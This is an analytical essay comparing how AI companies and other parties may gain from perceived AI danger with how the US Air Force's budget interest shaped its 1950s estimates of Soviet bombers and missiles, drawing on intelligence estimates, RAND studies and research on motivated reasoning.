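# Who gains from perceived AI danger, compared with the US Air Force's stake in the Soviet threat

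## What does it mean to gain from a danger?

In the 1950s the US Air Force gave high estimates of Soviet bomber and missile strength and asked Congress for bombers and missiles to match. Part of the threat it described, including the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, turned out not to exist. Today the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems warn that the technology could be catastrophic. Critics say that in both cases the people who describe the threat benefit when others believe them. But *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that when technology executives signed a statement on extinction risk from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, so did academics and politicians who do not share their commercial interests.

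The comparison is flawed because the Air Force offered protection from a danger that another country posed, whereas an AI company warns about the kind of product it sells. A general who overstated the number of Soviet missiles did not turn people against American ones. A chief executive who calls AI deadly may frighten customers and give legislators a reason to act, though investors can also take the warning as a sign that the product is powerful.

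To gain from a danger is to do better because other people believe in it, whether or not it is real. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways technology companies may gain from talk of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Such talk makes their products sound sophisticated, attracts recruits and investment, and may steer legislators towards rules that suit large firms. Media companies get a dramatic story. Most of the list comes from critics' essays and press commentary, so it is better read as a set of hypotheses than as findings.

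The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions*, a chapter on American defence politics, offers a theory of when such gains distort public debate. If the response to a threat brings large benefits to a few organisations and spreads its cost thinly over all taxpayers, those organisations have every reason to promote the threat and hardly anyone has a reason to check it. According to the chapter, this tendency is strongest in large organisations with a unified mission, such as the US Air Force. The costs of AI safety rules would instead fall on a handful of rich companies, while everybody would benefit. In such cases the theory predicts a feeble response to the threat, unless the rules also shut out those companies' rivals.

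### Four terms

A sponsor is whoever pays for an assessment of a danger or employs the assessors. The Air Force sponsored its own intelligence officers' missile counts, just as a drug company sponsors a trial it funds.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger or more certain than the evidence supports. It does not require lying. In an example from the Cato chapter, someone warns a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches, citing stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. Even if every story is true, they lead the beginner to overestimate the risk.

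Political scientists who studied the run-up to the 2003 Iraq war tried to make the term more exact. For Thrall and Cramer, who edited a book on the subject, it is an effort by elites to create concern beyond "the scope and urgency that disinterested analysis would justify". The word "effort" suggests that somebody is trying. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, looks at the claims themselves and gives four signs, any one of which is enough:

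- The claims go beyond what disinterested experts would accept as plausible.
- They take the worst case on one factual question after another, although the questions have little to do with each other.
- They hold alarming intelligence to a lower standard of proof than reassuring intelligence.
- They argue in a circle, as when US officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence of his weapons and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

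Repeated worst cases are the most useful sign for an outsider, because honest mistakes on unrelated questions should include both overestimates and underestimates. But the definitions all depend on a disinterested expert, and such experts are hard to find in AI. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that technology companies control the data researchers need to study their products and fund much of the research.

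Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In the textbook example, established firms support a costly licence because newcomers cannot afford it. Such a licence is a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or rule that burdens newcomers more than established firms. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) traces this version of capture to the economist George Stigler's 1971 work and adopts a broader definition, under which a policy must both go against the public interest and result from industry influence. A bad rule that no company sought is therefore not capture, and neither is a good rule that companies lobbied for. Lobbying that leaves the rules too weak can count as capture.

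That breadth matters for AI because people who accuse AI companies of seeking capture usually mean only Stigler's version. A company that fights all regulation may also be seeking capture. Wei and colleagues doubt that some of the accusers are sincere, since companies and investors have used the accusation against rules they disliked for their own reasons.

Complacency about the sponsor means understating the dangers of the sponsor's own products, forces or conduct. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice that the material damaged lungs, because their employees fell ill, and they chose not to disclose it.

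### How interest bends a judgement

None of these terms explains how a sponsor's gain would affect what people say about a danger. People can exaggerate deliberately, they can sincerely believe conclusions they reached through motivated reasoning, or the sponsor can hire and promote those who already agree. An investigator who looks for evidence of the wrong mechanism will find none and may conclude that the sponsor's interest did no harm.

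The simplest case is deliberate exaggeration, in which the speaker knows that the evidence is weaker than the claim. In Kaufmann's account of the Iraq war, senior officials settled on the policy first and then picked intelligence for its political usefulness. They portrayed Saddam Hussein as a madman whom no threat of retaliation could deter. Yet in a joint assessment in October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged him unlikely to launch an unprovoked attack on the United States with weapons of mass destruction. Exaggeration of this kind leaves one set of judgements inside the organisation and another in public, and archives, leaks and lawsuits can reveal the difference.

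In motivated reasoning, there is no gap between what people say and what they believe. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call the process "moral seduction": professionals often do not notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. Auditors make a good test because their profession demands independence but their clients pay them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 working auditors five accounting cases that the official rules did not clearly settle. Half of the auditors read that the firm under review had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the firm approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. Nobody had paid the auditors or threatened to take away a client, and the two groups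 differed only in who they read had hired them.

Further experiments in the same series tested whether people could overcome the bias when paid to be accurate. In one, volunteers advising the buyer or the seller of a company gave a public valuation, then a private one that earned a $3 bonus if it came within $3 million of a figure set by neutral experts. The private valuations were biased in the same direction as the public ones. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) found a similar bias at international debating competitions, where organisers assign sides at random. Debaters came to believe the facts that favoured their side, and neither an hour of argument with opponents nor a tenfold increase in the reward for accuracy removed the effect. The effect was smaller than in the laboratory, though, and the auditors' gap was only eight percentage points, so interest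 influenced these judgements but did not determine them.

So anyone who relied on private memos would wrongly clear a motivated reasoner. Better evidence comes from comparing the views of people who have the same training and facts but different employers, or one person's views before and after a job change.

Funders can bias a whole field by choosing whom to support, without changing any researcher's views. Holman and Bruner (2017) illustrate this in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* with drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test these drugs. A cautious group at Harvard wanted to count deaths, which took years. Others, including Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle, measured whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks and made the drugs look good. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure.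 Morganroth already held his views before he received industry money. The funded researchers published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on official advisory panels, until their method became the normal one even among scientists with no industry money. When Winkle found signs of deadly side effects, the companies cancelled his contracts. A large randomised trial later showed that the drugs raised the risk of death, and by one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people or more.

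Holman and Bruner then built a simulation to check that selection alone could do this. Twenty researchers choose between the company's drug, which has a 45% success rate, and an alternative with a 50% success rate. Each tries whichever looks better, shares the results with colleagues and updates by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Their methods differ, so a researcher's measurements may overstate or understate the drug's success rate. The company funds anyone whose method overstates it by more than a set margin, and the money pays for extra trials.

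The extra trials sway colleagues and also influence which methods newcomers use, because newcomers copy productive seniors. If researcher *k* runs *E*<sub>*k*</sub> trials in a round, the chance that a newcomer copies *k* is *E*<sub>*k*</sub> divided by the total number of trials run by all existing researchers. Funding made the group less likely to settle on the better option, and more funding reduced the likelihood further, even though no simulated researcher lies or changes a belief because of a grant. The money had no effect only when everyone began with the same method, since the company then had no researcher to favor over the others.

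The evidence of selection is therefore in hiring, grants and promotions, and above all in what happened to people who changed their minds. Selection can also happen without anyone at the top planning it. The Cato chapter observes that people who choose a career studying weapons tend to believe in using them, just as those who study foreign aid tend to believe in aid.

People on every side of the AI debate defend themselves by saying, "I believed this long before anyone paid me." That is a good answer to a charge of lying and a fair answer to a charge of motivated reasoning. It doesn't answer the charge that they were selected for their views, because people selected that way would already have held those views before they were paid. This applies equally to a researcher who worried about AI before safety grants existed and to a sceptic whom a company later hired.

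However, a sponsor may select people whose views are correct, so proof of selection does not show that those views are false. In the heart-drug case, a trial that counted deaths settled the question, and several industry-funded researchers helped lead it. No such trial can be run for human extinction, so the AI debate has to rely on weaker evidence.

### Two directions of error

The Air Force could misjudge both how many missiles the Soviets had and how safely its own crews handled nuclear weapons. A sponsor can overestimate an outside danger while underestimating one it creates itself, or the reverse.

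Kaufmann gives an example in a footnote. The Bush administration built support for war with Iraq both by inflating the Iraqi threat and by playing down the risks of the war, promising a short, cheap occupation that would end in a friendly democracy.

The tobacco industry gained from a danger it had no need to exaggerate. It hid research on the harms of smoking and, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount, promoted research on the link between asbestos and lung cancer. That link is real, and warning about it drew attention away from cigarettes. A sponsor's interest in a warning is therefore a poor guide to whether the warning is true, but a somewhat better guide to what the sponsor would prefer to leave out.

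With AI, dangers in the world are harder to separate from dangers the sponsor creates, because the companies' own work is part of the danger they describe. But warning that some future AI might escape human control is a claim about a whole technology and every firm that develops it, which is different from admitting that a chatbot now on sale gives dangerous advice to teenagers. A company could overstate the first danger and understate the second, which is roughly what critics suspect when they call existential risk a distraction from present harms. It could also play down both, as the maker of any hazardous product might.

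It takes evidence of both kinds to establish whether the Air Force and the AI companies did err in opposite directions. Inflated counts of Soviet missiles, for example, don't show how the Air Force judged its own accidents.

### Who has a stake in AI danger

The leading AI companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the systems and employ many of the people who assess them, so they sponsor judgements about their own products. Their investors gain when AI looks powerful and lose if rules or lawsuits hold it back. The foundations and wealthy donors who fund work on AI risk have no product to sell, but they look more influential and their past grants look wiser if the risk is real. Researchers get salaries, grants and standing from the subject, and whether alarm or reassurance serves them better depends a good deal on who pays them.

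Some of the same people also oppose regulation. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) names the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman among the founders of a super PAC, a US political committee that can spend without limit on campaigns. The super PAC has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. In 100 news articles that Birhane and colleagues analysed, the arguments that most often accompanied signs of capture were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that it is against the national interest. Appeals to the national interest can include a warning that a rival country will get ahead in AI, so opponents of AI regulation may also benefit from promoting a danger.

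## Did Air Force estimates of Soviet strength follow its budget interest?

Through the late 1950s the Air Force received a little under half of the US defence budget, and it wanted more. In 1956 the chiefs of the three services told a Senate subcommittee that they would need about $48 billion in total for fiscal year 1958: $23 billion for the Air Force, $13 billion for the Navy and $12 billion for the Army. The Eisenhower administration was trying to hold defence spending to about $35 billion a year, so more money for one service was likely to mean less for the others. *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings* (1957), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reprints the subcommittee's findings. The magazine's publisher, the Air & Space Forces Association, exists to support the Air Force, but these budget figures are the chiefs' own. By 1960, according to the magazine's *Arsenal of Airpower*,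 the Air Force accounted for 21% of all federal spending.

The Air Force also supplied most of the analysis of Soviet bombers and missiles that justified its budget requests. Government directives left military intelligence to the armed services and confined the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to economic and scientific subjects. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, find it unsurprising that the worst exaggerations came from the service most likely to benefit from them. The CIA, which published the study, also had an interest in that conclusion, having won the argument with the Air Force that the study recounts.

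### The bomber gap

In April 1954 American air attachés in Moscow watched a rehearsal for the May Day air show and saw 12 to 20 of a new long-range jet bomber, which the Americans named the Bison. At the Aviation Day show on 13 July 1955 they counted 28. Air Force analysts assumed about twice as many existed. Official forecasts then climbed steeply, and in 1956 the US intelligence agencies predicted that within four or five years the Soviet Union could have 500 bombers able to reach the United States. At one point the Air Force expected 600 to 800 Bisons alone.

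The display may have been a trick. Michael Krepon, an arms control specialist, states in Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) that the Soviets flew the same ten bombers past the stand six times. The journalist Fred Kaplan, whose history of the episode Bird and Bird reprint, treats the circling as unconfirmed later speculation. The forecasts rested mainly on a chain of assumptions about one factory, so the parade mattered less than is commonly believed.

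Kaplan describes how analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison plant in Moscow from captured German wartime photographs. They assumed that the plant ran two shifts, that its output would rise along the "learning curve" familiar to American aircraft makers, and that the Soviets would soon open a second plant. They also assumed that Soviet leaders wanted to strike a long list of American targets, which, according to US studies, would take about 500 bombers. The factory calculations also came out at about 500. This reasoning shows two of Kaufmann's signs of threat inflation. The analysts guessed high on one question after another, and they argued in a circle, using the Soviets' supposed aims to help establish the weapons that were meant to prove those aims.

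Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat who had been the first Secretary of the Air Force, opened hearings on air power in April 1956. The Air Force's chief of staff testified that he had asked for six more wings of heavy bombers, or about 300 B-52s. General Curtis LeMay led Strategic Air Command (SAC), which held the Air Force's long-range nuclear bombers. He told the senators that from 1958 the Soviets would be stronger than the United States and might feel that they should attack. Symington's subcommittee concluded that the Soviet Union already had more heavy jet bombers than the United States and was building them faster.

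Eisenhower's Defense Secretary, Charles Wilson, called the proposed increase for the Air Force "phony", according to *U.S. Air Force Budget* (1956) in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. He argued that the Soviet Bison bomber was much inferior to the American B-52 and that, without tanker planes to refuel it, it could reach few American targets unless its crews flew one-way missions. The Army and Navy campaigned in public for their own weapons. The Senate nevertheless voted the Air Force nearly $1 billion more than the administration wanted, according to The Press' *U.S. Vote For Air Power* (1956), and the final addition was about $900 million.

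That same summer the CIA began flying the U-2, a high-altitude spy plane, over the Soviet Union. Between 20 June and 10 July 1956 its pilots made eight flights behind the Iron Curtain and photographed nine long-range bomber bases. The Air Force had claimed that the Soviets had almost 100 Bisons, but the photographs showed none at these bases. CIA analysts finished their first reading of the film at the end of August, too late to affect the vote, but the White House could now refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s to "catch up".

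It could not explain the refusal, because the U-2 was secret. When the CIA produced lower Bison figures that November, some members of Congress suspected either that somebody had inflated the old figures to win money for the Air Force or that the White House had ordered the new ones cut to save money. From the outside, both suspicions were equally reasonable.

CIA economists under Edward Proctor used a cheaper method to reach the conclusion that the photographs supported. They studied the tail numbers of Bisons near the Moscow plant and found numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The Soviets were evidently building the bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. This halved the estimate and undermined the assumptions about shifts, efficiency and Soviet aims. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small to outweigh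 everything else it knew. Army intelligence, whose service stood to gain from a smaller bomber threat, sided with the economists.

The bomber scare brought the Air Force some money but not the force it wanted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *We're Heading for A 110-Wing Air Force* reported that the fiscal 1958 budget, which followed Symington's hearings, ended the service's goal of 137 wings. More money came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. The administration then asked Congress for extra defence funds, including $910 million for the Air Force, according to the magazine's *Aerospace Power… Today and Tomorrow*. Eisenhower had resisted spending more to meet a bomber threat that his own intelligence contradicted, but he agreed to spend more after Sputnik, which anyone with a radio could verify.

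### The missile estimates as a natural experiment

In Kaplan's account, the missile gap grew directly out of the bomber gap. Forecasters who had expected 500 Soviet bombers by the early 1960s predicted 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) instead. They did so in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment in which any US intelligence agency that disagrees can record its own view in a footnote. These footnotes allow an unusually good test of whether budget interest shaped the estimates, because agencies with different budgets were judging the same weapon at the same time from much the same evidence. If budget interest had no influence, an agency's errors should be unrelated to what it wanted to buy.

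Howard Stoertz, a CIA analyst who worked on the estimates, recalled in War and Peace in the Nuclear Age's *Interview with Howard Stoertz* (1986) that the agencies more or less agreed for two years, while they were asking how soon the Soviets *could* have 100 or 500 missiles. The Army and Navy accepted figures that did not suit them. The agencies split around the start of 1960, when they tried to estimate how many missiles the Soviets probably *would* have on launchers, ready to fire.

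The agencies also did not share everything at first. The Air Force kept its own list of suspected Soviet launch sites, and early in 1960 Earl McFarland, the Air Force colonel who chaired the interagency missile committee, had to demand it. By April an interagency working group had reviewed about 95 locations. It confirmed only the known test range, rated four others "possible", and rated none "probable". The fairest comparison is therefore the next estimate, in August 1960, when every agency had seen the Air Force's list, and by then the disagreement had grown.

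The table compares the forecasts with the number of launchers the Soviets actually had. It draws on three National Intelligence Estimates: *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, which the agencies approved in February 1960, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, from August 1960, and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, from 1961. The June 1961 row and the actual numbers come from a CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint, which took the actual numbers from later analysis of the whole Soviet programme.

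| Estimate | Launchers in | Majority (or CIA) | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIE 11-8-59, February 1960 | mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 | 4 |
| | mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | no dissent | 38 |
| | mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | no dissent | 91 |
| NIE 11-8-60, August 1960 | mid-1963 | 400 (CIA) | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| NIE 11-8-61, June 1961 | mid-1963 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 | 91 |
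| NIE 11-8/1-61, September 1961 | 1961 (current) | 10–25 | about 50 | no dissent | 4 (mid-1961) |
| | mid-1963 | 75–125 | about 250 | no dissent | 91 |

In February 1960 the Air Force forecast 185 for mid-1961, within the majority's range of 140 to 200. Every forecast for that date, including the Army's and Navy's, was wrong by a factor of at least 35. The Air Force went above the majority's range only for later years, forecasting 640 for mid-1963, when that range stopped at 450, and 880 for mid-1964. Nobody could check those later figures before Congress had voted on several more budgets.

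In August 1960, the Air Force's forecast of Soviet launchers for mid-1963 was 609 too high, and the CIA's was 309 too high. The CIA, which had no missiles to buy, therefore shared about half of the Air Force's error. By September 1961, American satellite photographs of much of the Soviet Union had removed the shared error, and the majority's new range of 75 to 125 contained the true figure of 91. The Air Force still estimated about 250, which was 159 too high, or about half of the 300 launchers by which its 1960 error had exceeded the CIA's.

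### What the extra missiles rested on

General James Walsh, the Air Force's intelligence chief, defended his higher figures in a long footnote to the February 1960 estimate. He argued from what he thought Soviet leaders wanted, and cited no factory or launch site that the other agencies had overlooked. He thought the Soviets were after "decisive military superiority", not just the ability to deter an American attack. He estimated that with 385 missiles on launchers by mid-1962 they could seriously threaten SAC's air bases and, to a lesser degree, American missile sites, and that they would then go on to 640 and 880.

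He also rated the Soviet missile as more accurate and reliable than his colleagues did. By itself, that should have lowered his forecast, since a planner with better missiles needs fewer of them to destroy the same bases. His high forecast came almost entirely from the ambition he assumed the Soviets had.

The majority also reasoned from Soviet aims, but assumed more modest ones. They calculated that 400 to 500 launchers in mid-1961 would give the Soviets a very high assurance of severely damaging SAC's bases, but they saw no sign of the crash programme that such a force would require, so they estimated a smaller one. By August they no longer trusted this kind of calculation, because small changes in the assumptions changed the answer too much. The Air Force dissented, maintaining in a footnote to the second National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviets would seek either to force their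 will on the United States by threat or to destroy it as a world power.

Two other footnotes in that document show how agencies could draw different conclusions from the same evidence. By then the search for Soviet launch sites had found almost nothing. The Army's intelligence chief complained that his colleagues were overestimating because they set aside this negative evidence as insufficient. His Air Force counterpart wrote that, "lacking contradictory information", the agencies should extend his steep rate of growth through 1965. Each officer's interpretation suited his own service's budget.

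The bomber forecasts diverged in the same way. In February 1960 the Air Force and the majority both estimated that the Soviets would have 135 heavy bombers in the middle of that year, while the Army estimated 125. For mid-1963 the majority expected 130, the Air Force 200 and the Army 75. Most agencies thought the Soviets would let their bomber force shrink as missiles took over its job. The Air Force expected both forces to grow, a forecast that supported more US spending and was more useful to a service that was buying both bombers and missiles.

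### Interests on every side

According to the CIA history that Bird and Bird reprint, the August 1960 estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes, which supported the short-term interests of the agencies that wrote them. This was also true of the agencies that came closest to the truth. A small Soviet missile force would have weakened the case for thousands of American missiles and left more money for ships and soldiers.

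The services were already quarreling over money in 1949. When admirals told Congress that year that strategic bombing was useless and immoral, their real concern was SAC's share of the budget, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Establishment*. The magazine may favor the Air Force, but it also quotes the Navy's top admiral, Louis Denfeld, objecting to "arbitrary Navy reductions".

The Army and Navy were therefore not disinterested judges. In February 1960 they supported an estimate of about 140 launchers for mid-1961, but by August they had lowered it to about 50. (Kaplan dates their low figures to February, but the documents place them in August.) The Army had a good reason, which was that no trace of deployment had been found. The Navy tended to guess low, which helped it on missiles but had badly misled it about the Soviet atomic bomb. Kaplan reports that the head of naval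 intelligence refused for years to believe that the Soviets had exploded one, because he had worked on the American bomb and could not imagine anyone else managing it.

Very few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the Army and Navy's figures seriously, Kaplan writes, partly because the politics behind them seemed so obvious. Yet those figures were the best forecast available. How far to discount an interested source is a separate problem, but this case shows the risk of discounting one side's estimates because of its interest while ignoring the other sides' interests.

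The White House also had an interest, because Eisenhower wanted to hold spending down and low estimates helped. When the agencies dropped the idea of a Soviet crash programme, Stoertz recalled, Symington charged that somebody had cooked the intelligence books to balance the budget books. Symington was right that lower estimates suited the administration, but he was wrong about the facts, since even the reduced estimates were several times too high.

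The CIA's estimates are the hardest to explain by budget interest alone. The agency had no bombers or missiles to buy, yet in August 1960 its forecast for mid-1963 was more than four times the true number. It did have other interests. Its director, Allen Dulles, hesitated to disown estimates that the agency had supported. Its younger analysts wanted a larger part in military intelligence, which they could win by proving the Air Force wrong, but that gave them a reason to produce low estimates rather than the high ones the CIA issued.

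Stoertz blamed missing evidence in a November 1968 paper for the agency's leaders, which survives in the CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970). American intelligence could follow Soviet missile tests closely with radar and other sensors, but it could not see into factories or search a country that covers a sixth of the world's land. Until 1961, analysts could not treat their failure to find launch sites as proof that there were none. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but military planners needed some. The analysts knew that the missile worked and that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was boasting of mass production, so they projected a smooth build-up.

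The build-up never came because the Soviets' first ICBM was a poor weapon. It was huge, needed an enormous amount of support equipment, and could not be kept fueled for long. The analysts later concluded that around 1958 Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a handful and wait for a smaller model. Khrushchev hid this because he, too, gained from the belief in a missile gap. In 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and the British, reported that Khrushchev's boasts were a bluff.

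Stoertz had taken part in the work he was defending, so he had his own reason to prefer an explanation based on honest mistakes. Still, the table supports his account. If missing evidence caused the overestimates, they should have fallen sharply once the evidence arrived, and the majority's did between June and September 1961. The Air Force's forecast for mid-1963 also more than halved, from 550 to about 250. But his account cannot explain why the Air Force, with the same new evidence, still expected at least twice as many launchers as the other agencies did.

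When an interviewer asked Stoertz in 1986 about the charge of vested interest, he answered that he had known some of the officers and that most were sincere. An officer from SAC, he said, believed as a professional that a great power would sensibly build a large intercontinental force, and so expected the Soviets to build one. He thought the Air Force had held to its estimate for too long because negative evidence is hard to interpret, not because anyone was lying. This is a persuasive defence against the charge of deliberate exaggeration, but it also closely describes how motivated reasoning and selection would work in a service that recruits people who believe in bombers and has them estimate how many the enemy will want.

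Differences within the Air Force also suggest that estimates followed budget interest. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which would operate the new weapons, gave higher estimates than Air Force headquarters did from the same photographs. Kaplan describes briefings in which George Keegan, a SAC intelligence officer, showed photographs of barn silos and medieval monasteries and said they concealed Soviet missiles. Headquarters came to accept that the Soviets were probably hiding missiles, but it would not go as far as Keegan did. His claims did not stop him from becoming the Air Force's chief of intelligence in the 1970s.

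The Air Force also influenced people who did not know about the dispute. It funded the RAND Corporation, a research institute whose studies of the vulnerability of SAC's bases impressed much of official Washington. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending its estimates to contractors, and RAND's analysts saw only the Air Force's figures. They followed good practice by testing their conclusions against lower numbers, using 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500. They thought these were generous reductions, unaware that some agencies expected only 50. RAND's analysts did not have to distort their judgements to favour the Air Force, because it had chosen the figures they worked from.

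One interested party improved the estimates by accident. Thomas Lanphier, a former president of the Air Force Association, worked for Convair, which built the Atlas ICBM. In August 1958 he and Symington told Dulles that CIA staff were hiding Soviet missile tests from him. McFarland's committee investigated and found that the Soviets had fired six ICBMs, as the CIA had said. Lanphier objected that Convair's engineers expected to need at least 20 tests before a missile was ready, so a country that had made six could not have the forecast 100 missiles in service within a year or two. He was right that the test count and the official forecast were inconsistent, but he wrongly concluded that the count was too low. Over the following months Dulles's staff came to accept that the forecast was too high.

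### The underestimates that followed, and Team B

The Air Force's theory of Soviet ambition proved more accurate in the next decade. The United States stopped adding ICBM launchers in 1967, at 1,054. In the mid-1960s most American estimators had expected the Soviet Union to settle for fewer. Instead it built faster than they forecast for several years, passed the American total by about 1970 and reached roughly 1,600. Air Force intelligence had kept dissenting with higher estimates, which were now closer to the truth. Stoertz conceded in his War and Peace in the Nuclear Age interview that the agencies made "a fair number of substantial underestimates" in the years after the missile gap.

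This success shows that the Air Force did not simply invent its claim about Soviet aims for the budget committees. The threat was real, though the Air Force predicted it several years too early. But the success does not show that the Air Force had learned to read the evidence better than its rivals. It had been predicting a Soviet drive for superiority since 1960 at the latest, and a forecaster who always leans high will be right whenever growth is fast, just as the Navy was right when growth was slow. The CIA's estimates swung from far too high to too low, which is also difficult to explain by any change in what the CIA stood to gain. Embarrassment over the missile gap may have made its analysts wary of raising another alarm.

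Critics of the CIA objected to the underestimates, and in 1976 George H. W. Bush, then the agency's director, agreed to let panels of outside experts examine the same secret evidence as the government's analysts and write competing assessments. These panels became known as Team B. Stoertz, by now the senior officer for estimates of Soviet strategic forces, led the government's side. The most contentious panel, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, studied Soviet strategic objectives. It concluded that the official estimates had focused too much on counting weapons and too little on Soviet intentions, and that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. Walsh had made a similar argument in his 1960 footnote.

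Some of the panel's reasoning also resembled the Air Force's. It found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a new way of detecting American submarines without listening for them, and suggested that they might therefore have deployed one that nobody had noticed. It also expected the Soviets to have about 500 of their new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many.

Retired Air Force officers sat on Pipes's panel, but most of its members had no weapons to sell and no service budget to protect. The organisers deliberately picked people who already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the official estimates did. This was a defensible way to test a consensus that had recently been too complacent, but it made the panel less reliable as a measure of the threat. Holman and Bruner found the same weakness in the heart-drug trials, where the company could get favourable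 results just by choosing researchers whose methods already favoured its product.

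## How did the Air Force judge the weaknesses and hazards of its own forces?

In the early 1950s Air Force planners assumed that they would learn of a Soviet attack early enough to launch their own bombers first. They paid more attention to placing those bombers within reach of the Soviet Union than to the risk of losing them on the ground, according to an essay by the defence analyst Carl Builder in RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996). The Air Force was relying on this early warning shortly before it began crediting the Soviets with hundreds of missiles they did not have. Analysts at RAND, working under an Air Force contract, challenged the assumption that the bombers would have time to take off.

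### Bombers on the ground

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND where to put its new overseas bomber bases. A lot of money depended on the answer, since Congress appropriated $3.5 billion for bases at home and abroad in fiscal 1952 alone. RAND gave the question to Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician who had recently managed research for a maker of prefabricated houses. At first he thought it was a routine logistics problem.

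*Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases* (Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues, 1954), known as R-266, started from SAC's existing plan for 1956. In peacetime, about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers, including some reconnaissance versions, would be kept mainly at 30 American bases. When war began, nearly all of them would fly to about 70 bases overseas and fight from there.

The team judged a base by its distance from its targets, from the best entry points through Soviet defences, from its supplies in the United States, and from the airfields from which the Soviets could attack it. They estimated how these distances affected costs and bomber losses, then compared the cost of destroying 80% of a set of Soviet industrial targets under several arrangements. Using tanker planes to extend a B-47's reach from 1,750 to 5,200 nautical miles multiplied the cost of the force by ten. A force that flew from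 America and refuelled only in the air cost 3.2 times as much as one that landed briefly overseas for fuel.

It was therefore cheaper to use overseas bases, but the team ruled out keeping bombers on them because too few would survive an attack. The team estimated how many aircraft the Soviets could send, how many would get through, what would be parked on each base and how much of it the bombs would destroy. SAC could lose 75% to 85% of its medium bombers based in the United States if the Soviets aimed 120 atomic bombs at it in one surprise raid. Adequate warning would cut the loss to less than 20%. Bombers overseas were more vulnerable, because most of their bases would get too little warning to evacuate. Five-sixths of the overseas bases were within 100 miles of the sea, which exposed them to weapons launched from submarines.

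Wohlstetter and his colleagues proposed keeping the bombers at home and using the overseas bases for refueling. They also wanted radar data to trigger SAC evacuations automatically, with the threshold low enough to cause two or three a year.

### What the Air Force did with the finding

The Air Force took the study seriously. Its chief of staff, General Hoyt Vandenberg, asked RAND to speed up the work in 1952. The team briefed headquarters staff and several commands, and an Air Force committee produced its own analysis in September 1953. This account comes from RAND's follow-up study, *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956). By 1954 Wohlstetter and colleagues were already describing the plan they criticised as "formerly programmed", and they noted that some medium-bomber wings had adopted refuelling bases.

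RAND's people remembered a less warm reception. Builder writes that many in the Air Force disliked the proposal and that the team made itself unpopular by pushing it so hard. James Digby, another veteran analyst, recalls in the same RAND volume that the service resisted the recommendations until about 1960, when Harry Rowen, one of the original team, argued for putting Atlas missiles in underground silos. Each account suits the people who gave it, since analysts who want a client to act have reason to stress how much it has already done, and RAND had reason to celebrate its independence in an anniversary book. The 1956 follow-up falls between the two accounts. It reported that the Air Force had plans for most of the kinds of protection RAND wanted but had not gone far enough with any.

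SAC seems to have relied on striking first. Robert Sprague, who helped lead a secret presidential review of American defences in 1957, told Fred Kaplan many years later about a practice alert in which no bomber took off within the likely warning time. Sprague recalled that LeMay was unworried, and told him that American planes were watching Soviet airfields and that if he saw the Soviets preparing to attack, he would hit them before they took off. The story rests on Sprague's memory, but RAND's analysts had thought the idea common enough to argue against in 1956. They objected that an American government would take too long to decide on such a strike, and that a large, unprotected force would give the Soviets a strong reason to attack first.

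RAND's analysts also criticised the war games that had reassured senior officials. In these games a Soviet attack devastated the United States, yet Strategic Air Command (SAC) still struck back with enormous force. The organisers had assumed that warning would arrive instead of letting the Soviet side try to avoid giving any. Some had the attackers fly straight at American defences, to exercise them, when a sensible enemy would have flown around them. This is the clearest evidence in the episode of complacency about the Air Force's own weaknesses, because the games should have tested SAC's vulnerability to an attack without warning and left it out. Not everyone in the Air Force was complacent, however. The studies that RAND cited to support its conclusion included work by analysts at Air Force headquarters and at its air defence command.

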